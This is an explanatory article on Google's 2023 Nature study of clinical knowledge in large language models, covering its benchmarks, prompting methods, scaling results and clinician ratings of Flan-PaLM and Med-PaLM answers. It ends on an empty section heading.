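# Do large language models encode clinical knowledge reliably? The 2023 Nature study and its critics

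## What it means for a language model to hold clinical knowledge

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network that has learned to predict text and can therefore answer questions. Patients and doctors both put medical questions to chatbots such as ChatGPT, which run on LLMs. In July 2023 *Nature* published *Large language models encode clinical knowledge*, in which researchers at Google reported record scores on several sets of medical questions, including 67.6% on questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. They added that their best system "remains inferior to clinicians". Later papers, including *This Treatment Works, Right?* (2026), cite the study as evidence that LLMs have internalised medical knowledge.

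Whether a language model encodes clinical knowledge depends on what "encode" means. Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Merging Clinical Knowledge into Large Language Models for Medical Research and Applications*, define clinical knowledge as information from studies on the causes, prognosis, diagnosis and treatment of diseases. Clinicians also need the skill to apply that information to individual patients. This skill is much harder to test in LLMs than the information itself.

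### How medical facts get into a model

An ordinary drug database stores facts as entries. Li and colleagues count 16,568 in DrugBank, one of the largest. Software that checks prescriptions looks up a pair of drugs and returns what the entry contains. Such software never misses an interaction that its database holds, as Blotske, Zhao and colleagues (2025) point out in *Drug-drug interaction identification using large language models*. A pharmacist can open the entry, see where it came from and correct it.

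An LLM learns clinical facts by predicting text, rather than by having them entered in a table. Its developers give it a very large body of text, cut into tokens (words or pieces of words), and at each point the network predicts the next token. Training then adjusts the network's weights, the millions or billions of numbers that determine its output, to give the token that really came next a higher probability. Suppose the text says that carbamazepine, an epilepsy drug, can make the contraceptive pill less effective. A network that gives "less effective" a higher probability at that point predicts better, so each sentence like this adjusts the weights slightly in that direction. The network learns the fact because it helps with prediction, but accurate prediction is a different goal from truth. Sha, Yu and colleagues (2026) note in *A roadmap for medical large language models* that this kind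 of training does not guarantee factual consistency.

Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *How do language models learn facts?*, describe learning facts as lossy compression, in which the weights keep only some of the information in the training text. They trained small models on biographies of invented people, then tested them on the same people in newly worded sentences, so that a model could not succeed by repeating a sentence it had seen. The models first learned general statistics, such as which birthplaces are common, then made no progress for a long stretch before learning facts about particular people. At the same time as they learned these facts, they began to give overconfident answers about people who had never appeared in training. The experiment covered one narrow kind of fact in a laboratory setting, but it suggests that learning facts and making them up are closely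 linked.

Researchers are still working out where in the network facts are stored. *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (2020), an influential early account, examines the feed-forward layers, which process each token separately. Each layer compares an incoming vector x with a large set of learned "keys" K and adds up the corresponding "values" V, weighted by how strongly each key matches. In symbols, FF(x) = f(x·Kᵀ)·V, where f is a simple non-linear function. Many keys match at once, so the output is a blend of values rather than a single stored entry.

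Studies of drug knowledge provide evidence of this blending. Khwaja, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Pharmacological Knowledge In Large Language Models*, copied internal activity from one run of a model into another to see which parts changed its answer about a drug's class. The parts that mattered were in the first ten layers and were spread over the tokens that make up the name of the class. A simple classifier could read the class almost perfectly from all of those tokens together, but hardly better than chance from any one of them. Marinescu, Gruber and Fajardo (2025), in *Medical Interpretability and Knowledge Maps of Large Language Models*, also traced most medical knowledge to the first half of the layers in a much larger model, Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters.

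A model's weights reflect its training text, including the gaps in that text. Rayeed, Stewart and Ma (2026), in *LABEL*, took 574 drugs and checked how often Wikipedia and PubMed abstracts name the conditions each drug treats and the conditions that rule it out. For the same drug, the odds that the text names a benefit were about twice the odds that it names a safety limit. They then asked a family of open models five-option questions. The largest model was 18.3 percentage points more accurate than the smallest on benefits, but only 5 points more accurate on safety limits. When the researchers supplied a passage that stated the safety limit, the models used it as well as they used a stated benefit, so missing text is a likelier explanation than poor reasoning. The largest model had 14 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, and a leading system may well have a narrower gap.

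A model can also get a fact right without having learned it as a separate fact. Drug names follow a system in which the ending shows the class, so names ending in "-cillin" are penicillin-type antibiotics. In *What's in a Name?*, Mo, Yang and colleagues (2026) altered the names of 653 real drugs piece by piece to find out which parts Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, relied on to answer multiple-choice questions. The model relied mainly on the ending for 206 drugs and on the whole name for 157, and it barely distinguished the real name from nonsense for 250.

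### Four claims inside one word

To say that a model encodes clinical knowledge can mean any of the following:

- **Recall:** the model can produce the right fact.
- **Consistency:** it still produces that fact when the wording of the question changes.
- **Signalling:** it indicates when it does not have the answer.
- **Usefulness:** its answers help in the care of patients.

Evidence for one of these is weak evidence for the others. For example, the correct answer to "Does carbamazepine interact with the contraceptive pill?" is yes. Carbamazepine makes the liver break down the pill's hormones faster, so the pill may fail and the patient needs another method of contraception.

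Most current models would probably get this right, since textbooks cover the interaction. They are less reliable on less well-known pairs and more detailed questions. Liang, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *ColdDDI* that open models without special training did little better than chance when asked directly whether two approved drugs interact. After training on the interactions of other drugs, a one-billion-parameter model found 89% to 93% of the interactions in which the two drugs share an enzyme, a transporter or a target, but only 40% to 62% of the rest. *MARD* (2026) tested models on the mechanisms of interactions, and GPT-4o and the newer Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored between 0.45 and 0.56 on F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that penalises both misses and false alarms.

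Patients may word the same question differently, writing "my seizure tablets", using a brand name, or asking in another language. The measured effects of such changes vary. *BioPulse-QA* (2026) paraphrased questions about drug labels, and three of four models kept within 0.02 of their original F1 score while OpenAI's o1 fell from 0.91 to 0.825. Typing errors made no difference to any of them. Changing the language can matter more. In *Performance of large language models in neonatal resuscitation assessments versus healthcare providers*, ChatGPT gave the right volume for flushing a line after epinephrine in all three English runs, but a wrong one in two of three Chinese runs. DeepSeek, a Chinese model, was wrong every time in English and right every time in Chinese.

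A model's answer can change even when a question is simply repeated. Blotske and colleagues asked GPT-4o-mini, MedGemma-27B and LLaMA3-70B about each of 250 drug pairs nine times, stating how serious the interaction was and asking whether that was correct. The models scored between 31 and 43 on a 100-point measure of how reliably they reached the right answer across the runs. All three are well behind the models of late 2026, and the test asked for the exact grade of severity, which is harder than a yes or no.

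Asking about a drug that does not exist tests whether a model signals that it is guessing. Mo and colleagues did this on a large scale, testing ten models, including Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5-mini, with names such as "dimicillin", which joins an invented stem to a real ending. The real ending made the models much more likely to treat the drug as genuine and to ascribe the properties of its class to it, even when "non-existent drug" was one of the options. Some models with extra medical training accepted almost any name, including pure nonsense. A pharmacist would also sensibly guess that dimicillin is an antibiotic, but the models were at fault because they rarely indicated that they were guessing. A plausible statement that is false or unsupported is a **hallucination**, and readers find it hard to spot because it looks just like a correct answer.

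Part of the problem may be that models don't always express the information they encode. *The strength of clinical evidence is recoverable from language model representations* (2026) found that a model's internal activity carried information about how strong the evidence for a clinical claim was, but the grade it stated did not. By contrast, MIND, the cautious psychiatric model in *Performance of a domain-specific large language model in answering patient questions* (2026), generally could not answer questions about drug interactions, which its developers think should be left to a clinician. MIND would fail the carbamazepine question on recall but pass on signalling if it always refers the question to a clinician.

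A model's knowledge of a fact helps a patient only if the model uses it when it is relevant. A woman who takes both drugs may ask a chatbot about her headaches and never mention the pill. A helpful answer would ask about contraception or warn her unprompted. The checklist of medical conversations in *Automatic Replication of LLM Mistakes in Medical Conversations* (2025) includes an item for managing this interaction, and all six results listed for it are failures. Leaving out something that the patient or clinician needed to be told is an **omission**, and it can occur even when every sentence in the answer is true. *Fact-Checking Large Language Model Responses to a Health Care Prompt* (Ryan, Davoren and Elwyn, 2026) looks at the patient's question. In its scenario, a 23-year-old woman asks about the safety of retinoids for acne, drugs that can cause birth defects. The paper illustrates how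 a model could help her rewrite her question to include the details that matter for safety.

### What each kind of test can show

Multiple-choice exams are the most common test and the easiest to run. A computer can mark them against an answer key, and anyone can give the same questions to a new model. They measure recall reasonably well, but the right answer is always among the options, and the number of options affects scores considerably. The three models Blotske and colleagues tested were right 82% to 87% of the time when they had to pick which of two drugs interacts with a third, and 69% to 80% of the time when they had to find the one interacting pair in a list of four to six drugs. Published questions also end up in models' training data. This is called **contamination**, and a contaminated score may reflect little more than memory of the questions.

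Long-form answers, which the model writes in free text and clinicians then rate, are closer to what a patient would read. Raters can notice an omission, a dangerous suggestion or a confusing explanation, which cannot be detected with an answer key. The Google researchers therefore used both methods, and had people judge answers for factuality, comprehension, reasoning, possible harm and bias. But the results depend on the raters. The study of MIND had too few psychiatrists to tell how far their own experience shaped their ratings. It also had no answers by clinicians for comparison, and did not blind the raters in a way that would limit prejudice against LLMs.

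A vignette is a short written patient case made for a test. In *ChatGPT as a Tool for Perioperative Safety*, researchers invented 40 surgical patients and asked GPT-5 to identify drug interactions. One was a 77-year-old man awaiting a bowel resection who took the antidepressant venlafaxine and the antibiotic linezolid, which together can cause a dangerous excess of serotonin. Researchers can use vignettes to test whether a model applies a fact to a case, and they can include whatever danger they want to study. But they cannot learn from vignettes whether a model would find the relevant details in a real patient's history, because the writer has already selected them.

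Tests on patient records include the clutter of real cases. Ceylan, Ekin and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating a large language model (ChatGPT-5) for detecting potential drug–drug interactions*, gave GPT-5 the medication lists of 101 intensive-care patients in September 2025 and asked for major or contraindicated interactions only. It raised 726 alerts. UpToDate, the hospital's rule-based checker, put only 80 of those in its two most serious categories and listed no interaction for 349. A doctor who had to read all 726 alerts would soon start ignoring them. Some of the extra alerts may still have been right, since the checker can miss interactions too. Studies of patient records usually have this weakness because they need a reference answer, and in real medicine that answer is often disputable. Nobody acts on the model's output in such a study, so it cannot show how the alerts would have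 affected patients.

Only a trial with users can measure how a model affects medical decisions and patients' health. Patients or doctors work through a problem with the model, others work without it, and researchers compare the two groups' decisions or, better, the patients' outcomes. Such trials are slow and expensive, and models change in the meantime. Even the MIND study, which involved no trial, appeared in August 2026 with answers generated in mid-2025. By the time it appeared, the two commercial systems it tested had been updated by their makers. **Clinical readiness** means evidence, beyond test scores, that a system is safe and useful for a stated medical use. The stated use matters because a model that is ready to draft a discharge letter may be unfit to check a prescription.

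### What the pass mark means

Reports on medical LLMs often say that a model "passed" the United States Medical Licensing Examination (USMLE), which has three parts called steps. According to USMLE's *Scores & Transcripts*, candidates typically need to answer about 60% of the multiple-choice items correctly to pass, though the exact percentage varies between steps and between versions of each. A committee sets the passing standard as a level of proficiency, not a quota, and reviews it every three or four years. In July 2025 it raised the standard for Step 2 CK, the clinical knowledge exam, from 214 to 218 on the exam's three-digit scale (USMLE, *Change to Step 2 CK Passing Standard Begins July 1, 2025*, 2025).

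The USMLE passing threshold is for human candidates, who must also meet other requirements for a licence. The Federation of State Medical Boards lists these in *About Physician Licensure*: a medical degree, at least one year of postgraduate training (two or three in some states), and a check of the applicant's mental, moral and physical fitness to practise. The exam is built around that supervised training. Step 2 CK covers knowledge for patient care under supervision, according to the American Medical Association's *USMLE® Step 1 & 2*, and candidates generally take Step 3, which covers independent care, after their first year of residency. The boards can assume that a candidate who scores 65% has also examined patients, taken histories and had senior doctors correct their mistakes, but a model with the same score has no similar experience.

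Candidates also usually score above the pass mark. The Sheriff of Sodium's *How is the three-digit USMLE score calculated?* (2020), a post on a medical education blog, uses data from a licensing exam of about 320 questions, which the blogger believes was Step 2 CK. The average candidate answered between 73% and 75% of the questions correctly.

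## How the 2023 study tested models on medical exam questions

### Scores before the study

Until late 2022, language models scored well below the 60% or so that candidates typically need on the USMLE. Researchers often measured this with MedQA, a set of questions compiled from medical board exams for *What Disease does this Patient Have?* (Jin, Pan and colleagues, 2020). It has 12,723 questions in English and more in Chinese. The paper's best system searched for relevant documents and chose an answer from them. It got 36.7% of the English questions right, compared with the 25% expected from guessing among four options.

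One way to do better was to train a model on medical text. Stanford CRFM (2022), a university research centre, released PubMedGPT, a model with 2.7 billion parameters (weights) trained only on biomedical abstracts and papers. After further training on MedQA's practice questions, it scored 50.3%, which the Stanford team announced as a new record. GPT-Neo, a model of the same size trained on a more general mix of text, scored 33.3%, so the choice of training text matters a good deal.

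Liévin, Hother and colleagues (2022), in *Can large language models reason about medical questions?*, tested OpenAI's GPT-3.5 series, general-purpose models with 175 billion parameters and no special medical training. In July 2022 they asked InstructGPT, a version trained to follow instructions, to answer directly, and it scored 46.0% on MedQA. Adding passages from Wikipedia to the prompt raised the score to 47.3%, and a majority vote over twelve differently prompted answers reached 53.1%. In December they tested Codex, a version trained on computer code. With five worked examples in the prompt and a vote over 100 answers to each question, it scored 60.2%, just over the 60% they took as the pass mark.

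A medical expert on the team also read 50 of InstructGPT's explanations, 16 of which led to the right option and 34 to a wrong one. Of the 34, 22 still contained a correctly recalled medical fact, and 29 contained a faulty step of reasoning. Four of the 16 successful explanations showed wrong or insufficient knowledge. This is one reader's judgement of a small sample from a model that is now very old, but it shows that choosing the correct option is only a loose indicator of medical knowledge.

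### The seven question sets

The Google researchers wanted a broader test than MedQA alone, so in *Large language models encode clinical knowledge* they combined six existing question sets with one of their own and called the collection MultiMedQA. Development questions are for building prompts or training models, and test questions are for scoring.

| Set | Development / test questions | Where the questions come from | Form of answer |
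|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 11,450 / 1,273 | US medical licensing exam style | One of 4 or 5 options |
| MedMCQA | about 187,000 / 6,100 | Indian medical entrance exams | One of 4 options |
| PubMedQA | 500 / 500 | Abstracts of medical research papers | Yes, no or maybe |
| MMLU clinical topics | 123 / 1,089 | Exams in six medical and biological subjects | One of 4 options |
| LiveQA | 634 / 104 | Questions people sent to the US National Library of Medicine | Free text |
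| MedicationQA | none / 674 | Common questions from the public about medicines | Free text |
| HealthSearchQA | 3,173 in all | Common health searches | Free text |

The researchers built the new dataset, HealthSearchQA, by entering medical conditions and symptoms into a search engine and collecting the questions it displayed, such as "Is blood in phlegm serious?" It has no reference answers. LiveQA and MedicationQA have reference answers, but the researchers did not use those answers because some came from automated tools or from people without clinical training. A computer cannot reliably mark free-text answers to questions like these, so only the four multiple-choice sets produced exam scores.

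Those four sets test different things. A MedQA question averages about 117 words and usually describes a patient, while a MedMCQA question averages 13 words and often asks for a single fact. PubMedQA gives a study's abstract and asks what the study found, so it mainly tests reading. The MMLU topics come from a general benchmark of 57 subjects, and some have little to do with patients. One college medicine question asks for the main factors that determine success in sport. Researchers still use these sets. *MedMASLab* (2026), a framework for testing teams of medical AI agents, includes both MedQA and the MMLU topics. It describes the MMLU items as patient-centred scenarios, but the sample it prints asks only what a "dished face" profile is often associated with.

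MedQA is also less closely tied to the real licensing exam than reports of a "pass" suggest. Stanford CRFM traces the questions to online practice exams. *Large language models encode clinical knowledge* gave the US national medical board's examination as their source in the preprint, but called them "USMLE-style" in the *Nature* version. MedQA pools questions from all three steps of the exam, which human candidates must pass separately. A score of 60% on MedQA is therefore at best roughly equivalent to a pass.

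### One question worked through

One MedQA question describes a 65-year-old man whose arms and legs have gradually stiffened and who has become slow at everyday tasks. His hands tremble at rest, but less when he moves them deliberately. He walks with short, shuffling steps and does not swing his arms. His symptoms improve after a doctor prescribes an antiviral drug. The task is to identify the drug from amantadine, ribavirin, acyclovir, levodopa and zidovudine.

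To answer, a candidate first has to recognise Parkinson's disease, which the question never names. Levodopa is the tempting choice because it is a standard treatment for Parkinson's, but it is not an antiviral. Ribavirin, acyclovir and zidovudine are antivirals but do not treat Parkinson's. Amantadine is the only option that is an antiviral and also treats Parkinson's. Flan-PaLM, which produced the study's headline scores, chose amantadine and gave essentially this explanation, including the reason for rejecting levodopa.

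The question requires more than looking up a drug. But textbooks and exam writers often feature amantadine's two uses, so a model could also reach the answer by association, without working through the options. As in any vignette, the writer has also selected the relevant signs in advance. The Google researchers acknowledge this limitation, writing that multiple-choice questions are easier than clinical work, partly because experts choose cases that have a generally preferred answer.

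### PaLM and Flan-PaLM

PaLM was Google's large general-purpose language model of 2022. Google trained it in three sizes, with 8, 62 and 540 billion parameters. Each made one pass through the same 780 billion tokens of web pages, books, Wikipedia, news articles, computer code and social media conversations. The study could therefore compare models that differed mainly in size.

After this kind of training, a model continues text, which is not quite the same as answering a question. To address this, Google used instruction tuning, which is further training on a large collection of tasks that each begin with an instruction, some solved examples, or both. This produced Flan-PaLM, in the same three sizes. The tasks were not chosen for medicine, so instruction tuning should mostly have taught the model to do what a prompt asks.

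### Three ways to prompt a model

The researchers tried three prompting methods. None of them changes the model's weights, so any gain comes from better use of what the model has already learned.

In **few-shot prompting**, the model sees a few solved questions before the one it has to answer. The MedQA prompt starts with a line introducing multiple-choice questions about medical knowledge, followed by five questions with their options and correct letters. The test question comes last and ends with "Answer:", so the most natural continuation is a letter. A panel of clinicians helped choose the examples. For PubMedQA, the researchers used at most three examples because the abstracts are long.

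**Chain-of-thought prompting** adds written reasoning to each solved example, and the model follows the pattern by writing out its own reasoning before it gives an answer letter. For the man with the tremor, it might name Parkinson's disease, note that the drug must be an antiviral, and then choose amantadine. The model predicts each step from text that includes the earlier steps, which can help when a problem is too long to solve in one go. This also carries early mistakes forward.

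**Self-consistency** means sampling several answers to the same question and taking the most frequent one. Software can pick at random among the likely next tokens, so the same prompt can lead to different reasoning. The researchers sampled 11 chains of thought per question and counted how often each answer letter came up.

Suppose that the 11 samples for the Parkinson's question came out like this (the numbers are invented):

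- amantadine: 6
- levodopa: 4
- ribavirin: 1

The system answers amantadine. A single sample would have been right only about 55% of the time. Liévin and colleagues, who used the same method with Codex, estimate the model's probability of an answer as the share of samples that end in that answer. Here that is 6/11 for amantadine and 4/11 for levodopa.

Voting helps because it amplifies a model's tendency towards the right answer. If a question has two plausible options and each sample independently has a 55% chance of being right, a majority of 11 samples will be right about 63% of the time. If each sample has only a 45% chance, voting lowers the chance of a right answer to about 37%.

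Liévin and colleagues give an example of that risk. They asked InstructGPT which factor most strongly indicated a poor prognosis for a 9-year-old boy with leukaemia. The correct answer was a chromosomal abnormality. With one prompt, the model chose it and wrote that children generally do better than adults. With two other prompts, it chose the boy's age, once writing that children under 10 are much more likely to relapse. A majority vote among the three answers would have been wrong, even though one of them was right.

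### The scores

Flan-PaLM with 540 billion parameters scored 67.6% on the 1,273 MedQA questions with four options and 62.0% on the harder version with five. It scored 57.6% on MedMCQA and 79.0% on PubMedQA, where a single human rater had scored 78.0%. Its scores on the MMLU topics ranged from 71.9% in anatomy to 88.9% in college biology, with 80.4% in clinical knowledge and 83.8% in professional medicine.

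The MedQA figure is fairly reliable. The score hardly changed across four runs, although a test of this length still leaves a margin of error of two or three points either way. The PubMedQA result is much less reliable because the test set has only 500 questions. The model beat the human rater by one point, or five questions, and the previous best model, BioGPT, by about four questions. Stanford CRFM notes that BioGPT's 78.2% came from a version of the test that included the answer text in the context, so the two models' scores are not strictly comparable. The Google researchers suggest that PubMedQA may have a natural ceiling near the human score, which seems plausible because one of the permitted answers is "maybe".

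No single prompting method produced all of Flan-PaLM's record scores. Its scores on MedQA and MedMCQA came from self-consistency, while its 79.0% on PubMedQA came from plain few-shot prompting. With self-consistency, it scored 75.2% on PubMedQA, below both BioGPT and the human rater. Choosing the best method for each dataset is common in this field.

The size of Flan-PaLM's lead on MedQA depends on the comparison. The researchers describe its score as more than 17 points above the previous best, PubMedGPT's 50.3%. But Liévin and colleagues reported 60.2% for Codex, another general-purpose model, in December 2022, the same month the Flan-PaLM preprint appeared. Flan-PaLM's lead over Codex was still clear, at 7.4 points. On MedMCQA, Codex scored 59.7% on the validation questions, apparently the same ones on which Flan-PaLM scored 57.6%. The *Nature* version cites Liévin and colleagues as one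 of its two closest precedents, yet still gives PubMedGPT's score as the record that Flan-PaLM beat.

Two other models' results beat Flan-PaLM's record on MedQA in the spring of 2023, a few months before *Nature* published the Flan-PaLM study. In the 2024 journal version of their paper, Liévin and colleagues list 86.1% for OpenAI's GPT-4 and 86.5% for Google's own Med-PaLM 2, against 87.0% for human experts.

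### What size, tuning and prompting contributed

The researchers also ran ablations, experiments that change one part of a system at a time to see how much it matters. To measure the effects of model size and instruction tuning, they gave PaLM and Flan-PaLM the same few-shot prompts at all three sizes. The scores are percentages.

| Set | Model | 8 billion | 62 billion | 540 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
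| MedQA | PaLM | 25.7 | 40.9 | 58.9 |
| MedQA | Flan-PaLM | 35.4 | 46.1 | 60.3 |
| MedMCQA | PaLM | 26.7 | 43.4 | 54.5 |
| MedMCQA | Flan-PaLM | 34.5 | 46.2 | 56.5 |
| PubMedQA | PaLM | 34.0 | 57.8 | 55.0 |
| PubMedQA | Flan-PaLM | 67.6 | 77.2 | 79.0 |

On the two exam sets, where the model had to supply the medical knowledge itself, accuracy roughly doubled between the smallest and the largest model. PaLM's smallest version did little better than guessing, so the doubling understates its improvement. On PubMedQA, where the abstract supplies the facts, Flan-PaLM gained much less from size, and PaLM did slightly worse at 540 billion parameters than at 62 billion.

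Instruction tuning improved scores at every model size, but by varying amounts. On MedQA it added almost 10 points to the smallest model and only 1.4 to the largest, which had 540 billion parameters. On PubMedQA it added 24 points to that same large model. Most likely, tuning mainly trained the models to do the task. The large PaLM already encoded most of the medical knowledge needed for the exams but was poor at reading an abstract and answering yes, no or maybe. Small models probably lacked some of the knowledge and were also poor at the task.

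The effect of prompting was more surprising. These are the scores of the largest Flan-PaLM with each method:

| Set | Few-shot | Chain of thought | Self-consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 60.3 | 60.3 | 67.6 |
| MedMCQA | 56.5 | 53.6 | 57.6 |
| PubMedQA | 79.0 | 77.2 | 75.2 |

Chain-of-thought prompting alone did not improve accuracy on MedQA and reduced it on the other two sets. The researchers suggest that a medical question allows many lines of reasoning, and that a single sample may follow a poor one. Liévin and colleagues had found much the same with InstructGPT, which scored 46.1% on MedQA with step-by-step prompts and 46.0% without, and did clearly worse with them on the other sets. Both teams used models from 2022, however, and developers have since trained models specifically to reason at length before answering.

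Sampling 11 chains of thought and taking a majority vote raised the model's MedQA score by 7.3 points from its few-shot score of 60.3%. The weights were identical in both conditions, so the gain cannot come from extra knowledge. It came from questions that the model tended to answer correctly but did not get right every time. The few-shot score therefore understated what the weights contained, but the model's grasp of those questions was also unsteady. Most people ask a chatbot a question once, so they get a single sample, not the result of a vote. The researchers also used the spread of votes in a separate experiment on withholding doubtful answers.

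The researchers do not explain why self-consistency lowered the model's PubMedQA score. Chain-of-thought prompting had already lowered it by almost two points, perhaps because reasoning at length about a short abstract leads the model away from what the abstract reports. If so, taking a majority vote among answers reached this way would amplify the error.

### Why the researchers saw knowledge in the scaling result

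The Google researchers interpreted the scaling result as evidence that the larger models had more medical ability. PaLM's training was general, and nobody had trained it specifically on the MedQA questions. The smallest PaLM had the same training text and prompts as the largest but scored at chance, so the researchers argued that the largest model's higher score, 58.9%, must have come from what a bigger network could retain from that text and do with it. This fits the view of training as lossy compression, in which a network with more weights can keep more of the detail.

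The Flan-PaLM figures suggest that larger models are not simply better at taking tests. Instruction tuning should remove much of a small model's difficulty with the format, and it did add almost 10 points to the smallest model's MedQA score, but the largest Flan-PaLM still scored 25 points higher than the smallest. The researchers also checked the training data for the exam questions, found minimal overlap, and concluded that memorisation alone could not explain the larger model's gains.

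Some smaller models also scored well. PubMedGPT, a 2.7-billion-parameter model trained on medical text and practice questions, beat the 62-billion-parameter Flan-PaLM on MedQA by four points. *BioMedLM* (2024), a later paper on the same model, reports 57.3% on MedMCQA, almost level with a Flan-PaLM 200 times its size. Liévin and colleagues later found that Llama 2, an open model with 70 billion parameters, scored 62.5% on MedQA, beating Codex, which was more than twice as large. These findings don't contradict the scaling result, which compares models that had the same training, but they do mean that size is a poor guide to a model's medical knowledge when the training differs.

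The researchers also suggest that answering medical questions may be an "emergent ability", one that is absent in small models and improves rapidly beyond a certain size. The MedQA scores only weakly support this. PaLM gained about 15 points between 8 and 62 billion parameters and 18 points between 62 and 540 billion. Each step multiplied the size by roughly eight, so the rise looks steady, though three sizes are too few to be sure.

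The scope of the result is also open to question. In the preprint, the researchers wrote that "medical answering performance" improves with scale and that it requires recall, reading comprehension and reasoning. In *Nature*, they concluded that "medical answering capabilities" improved with scale, and listed those three skills as the capabilities. The second claim is stronger, and the exam scores alone cannot establish it, because a single percentage does not show which of the three skills improved. The scores do support the claim that larger models could recall and use more of the medicine in their training text when a question gave them options to choose from.

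### Flan-PaLM and Med-PaLM

All the scores given so far for Google's 2023 study belong to PaLM or Flan-PaLM, though people often credit them to Med-PaLM, the study's best-known system. Liévin and colleagues, for example, call December 2022 a turning point and credit the new records on medical benchmarks to Med-PaLM, ChatGPT and GPT-4, without mentioning Flan-PaLM there. Med-PaLM is Flan-PaLM with a small learned addition to its input, which the researchers designed to improve the free-text answers that clinicians rated.

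In a preliminary experiment, the researchers applied the kind of training used for Med-PaLM to the multiple-choice sets and scored 67.2% on MedQA, about the same as Flan-PaLM's 67.6%. Some confusion is understandable, because later papers quote the 67.2% as Med-PaLM's score. The extra training didn't improve the exam score, so any improvement had to show in the written answers.

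## How clinicians judged the models' written answers

Flan-PaLM set records on exam questions but often wrote poor answers to ordinary people's health questions. Clinicians judged only 61.9% of these answers to be in line with the scientific consensus, even though the model's prompts contained worked examples. The Google researchers developed Med-PaLM to improve them.

### Instruction prompt tuning

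Developers often adapt a model to a new field by fine-tuning it, which means adjusting all of its weights on examples from that field. For a model with 540 billion weights, this takes a great deal of computation, and clinicians would have had to write many examples. The researchers used a less demanding method they call **instruction prompt tuning**, which leaves the model's weights unchanged and trains only a short string of vectors placed before every prompt.

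A language model converts each token of its input into a vector, a list of numbers. In the largest PaLM, each vector has 18,432 numbers. When a person writes a prompt, every vector belongs to a real token. But the network can process any vector of the right length, so training can search for useful vectors that match no word at all. The researchers call these soft tokens. As *Large language models encode clinical knowledge* describes it, the method has five steps:

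1. Collect training examples from several tasks, each with its own written instructions.
2. Freeze the model, so that none of its weights can change.
3. Create a matrix P with p rows and e columns and fill it with random numbers. Each row is one soft token, and e is the length of the model's vectors.
4. Put P in front of the input. If the instructions and the question take up n tokens, the model now receives p + n vectors.
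5. Check how probable the model finds the clinician's answer, adjust P to make that answer more probable, and repeat.

In symbols, let X be the vectors of the written prompt and y₁, …, y_T the tokens of the clinician's answer. Training looks for the P that minimises

L(P) = −Σₜ log p(yₜ | P, X, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁).

The objective is the same kind as in ordinary training, except that only P can change. According to the preprint, the researchers used 100 soft tokens, so P held about 1.84 million numbers, or one for every 293,000 weights in the frozen model. They trained P for 200 steps on batches of 32 examples.

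The researchers began every prompt with the same 100 soft tokens, followed by the instructions and worked examples for that question set, and then the question. Earlier versions of prompt tuning used such learned vectors in place of the written prompt.

The quality of the examples mattered a great deal because there were so few. The researchers drew questions at random from HealthSearchQA, LiveQA and MedicationQA, and five clinicians in the US and the UK wrote model answers. The clinicians removed questions they felt they could not answer ideally, for instance because nobody knows the answer. That left 65 examples (the preprint gives 40), probably few of which showed the model how to answer a question that medicine has not settled.

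The researchers had one clinician rank the answers from several trained versions of the model, because automatic scores may not match human judgement of written answers. They chose Med-PaLM on this basis, so the selection criterion was close to what the final evaluation measured, though the questions were different.

### How the ratings worked

The researchers randomly picked 140 questions for the evaluation, 100 from HealthSearchQA and 20 each from LiveQA and MedicationQA. None had been used as a training example. They were general questions with no details about a particular patient, such as "How do you know if ear pain is serious?" and "How serious is hepatitis A?"

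Flan-PaLM, Med-PaLM and a panel of clinicians each wrote one answer to every question. Nine other clinicians, based in the US, the UK and India, then rated the answers without being told the source. Each answer had only one rater.

The raters answered twelve questions about each response. Four covered whether it agreed with the scientific consensus, contained anything it should not, left out anything it should have included, or gave information that was wrong for a particular group of patients. Two covered how serious and how likely any harm would be if someone acted on the response. To rate seriousness, the researchers adapted a scale that the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality designed for recording harm to patients during their care, which runs from no harm to death. The remaining six covered whether the response showed any evidence of correct or incorrect comprehension, recall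 or reasoning.

Before the main round, three clinicians rated the same 25 answers from each question set, and the team revised the instructions until the clinicians' ratings converged. This shows that clinicians could use the scheme, but not how often two of them would have disagreed in the main round, when only one clinician rated each answer.

Five people without medical training, all based in India, also judged whether each answer addressed the question and whether it was helpful.

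Hiding the source of answers from raters works only if the answers themselves don't reveal it. In Bloomberg's *Google's AI for Medicine Shows Clinical Answers More Than 90% Accurate* (2023), a team member recalled that Alan Karthikesalingam, a physician and one of the study's leaders, could easily tell the model's early answers from the clinicians' but no longer could by the end of the project. The answers still differed in length. Singhal, Tu and colleagues (2025) returned to the same 140 questions in *Toward expert-level medical question answering with large language models*, where the median Med-PaLM answer was about 566 characters long and the median physician's answer about 338. Length may have given raters a clue to the source, and longer answers also have more room to cover what raters might look for.

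### What the raters found

The table gives the percentage of answers that raters put in each category. Clinicians gave the ratings in the first five rows.

| | Flan-PaLM | Med-PaLM | Clinicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agrees with scientific consensus | 61.9 | 92.6 | 92.9 |
| Could lead to harm | 29.7 | 5.9 | 5.7 |
| Leaves out important information | 47.6 | 15.3 | 11.1 |
| Contains incorrect or inappropriate content | 16.1 | 18.7 | 1.4 |
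| Contains biased content | 7.9 | 0.8 | 1.4 |
| Helpful, according to lay raters | 60.6 | 80.3 | 91.1 |

Tuning improved the answers on most measures. Of the 140 answers, the number that could lead to harm fell from about 42 to about eight, and the number with important omissions fell from about 67 to about 21. These differences are too large to be due to chance. The preprint also breaks the harm ratings down by severity. Raters thought that 11.0% of Flan-PaLM's answers could lead to severe harm or death, compared with 1.7% of Med-PaLM's and 1.1% of the clinicians'.

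The raters also found evidence of correct recall of medical knowledge in 76.3% of Flan-PaLM's answers and 95.4% of Med-PaLM's. Sixty-five examples can't have taught the model the answers to 140 other questions, so most of the additional knowledge in Med-PaLM's answers must already have been in Flan-PaLM's weights. The same was true of the knowledge behind the higher MedQA score from majority voting.

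The recall ratings are only weak evidence that Med-PaLM matched the clinicians' medical knowledge, because an answer passed if it mentioned a single relevant or correct fact. The clinicians scored 97.8% on this measure. Raters also looked for incorrect recall, which they found in 16.9% of Med-PaLM's answers and 3.6% of the clinicians'. They found incorrect reasoning in 10.1% and 2.3%, respectively.

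### Fuller answers with more wrong content

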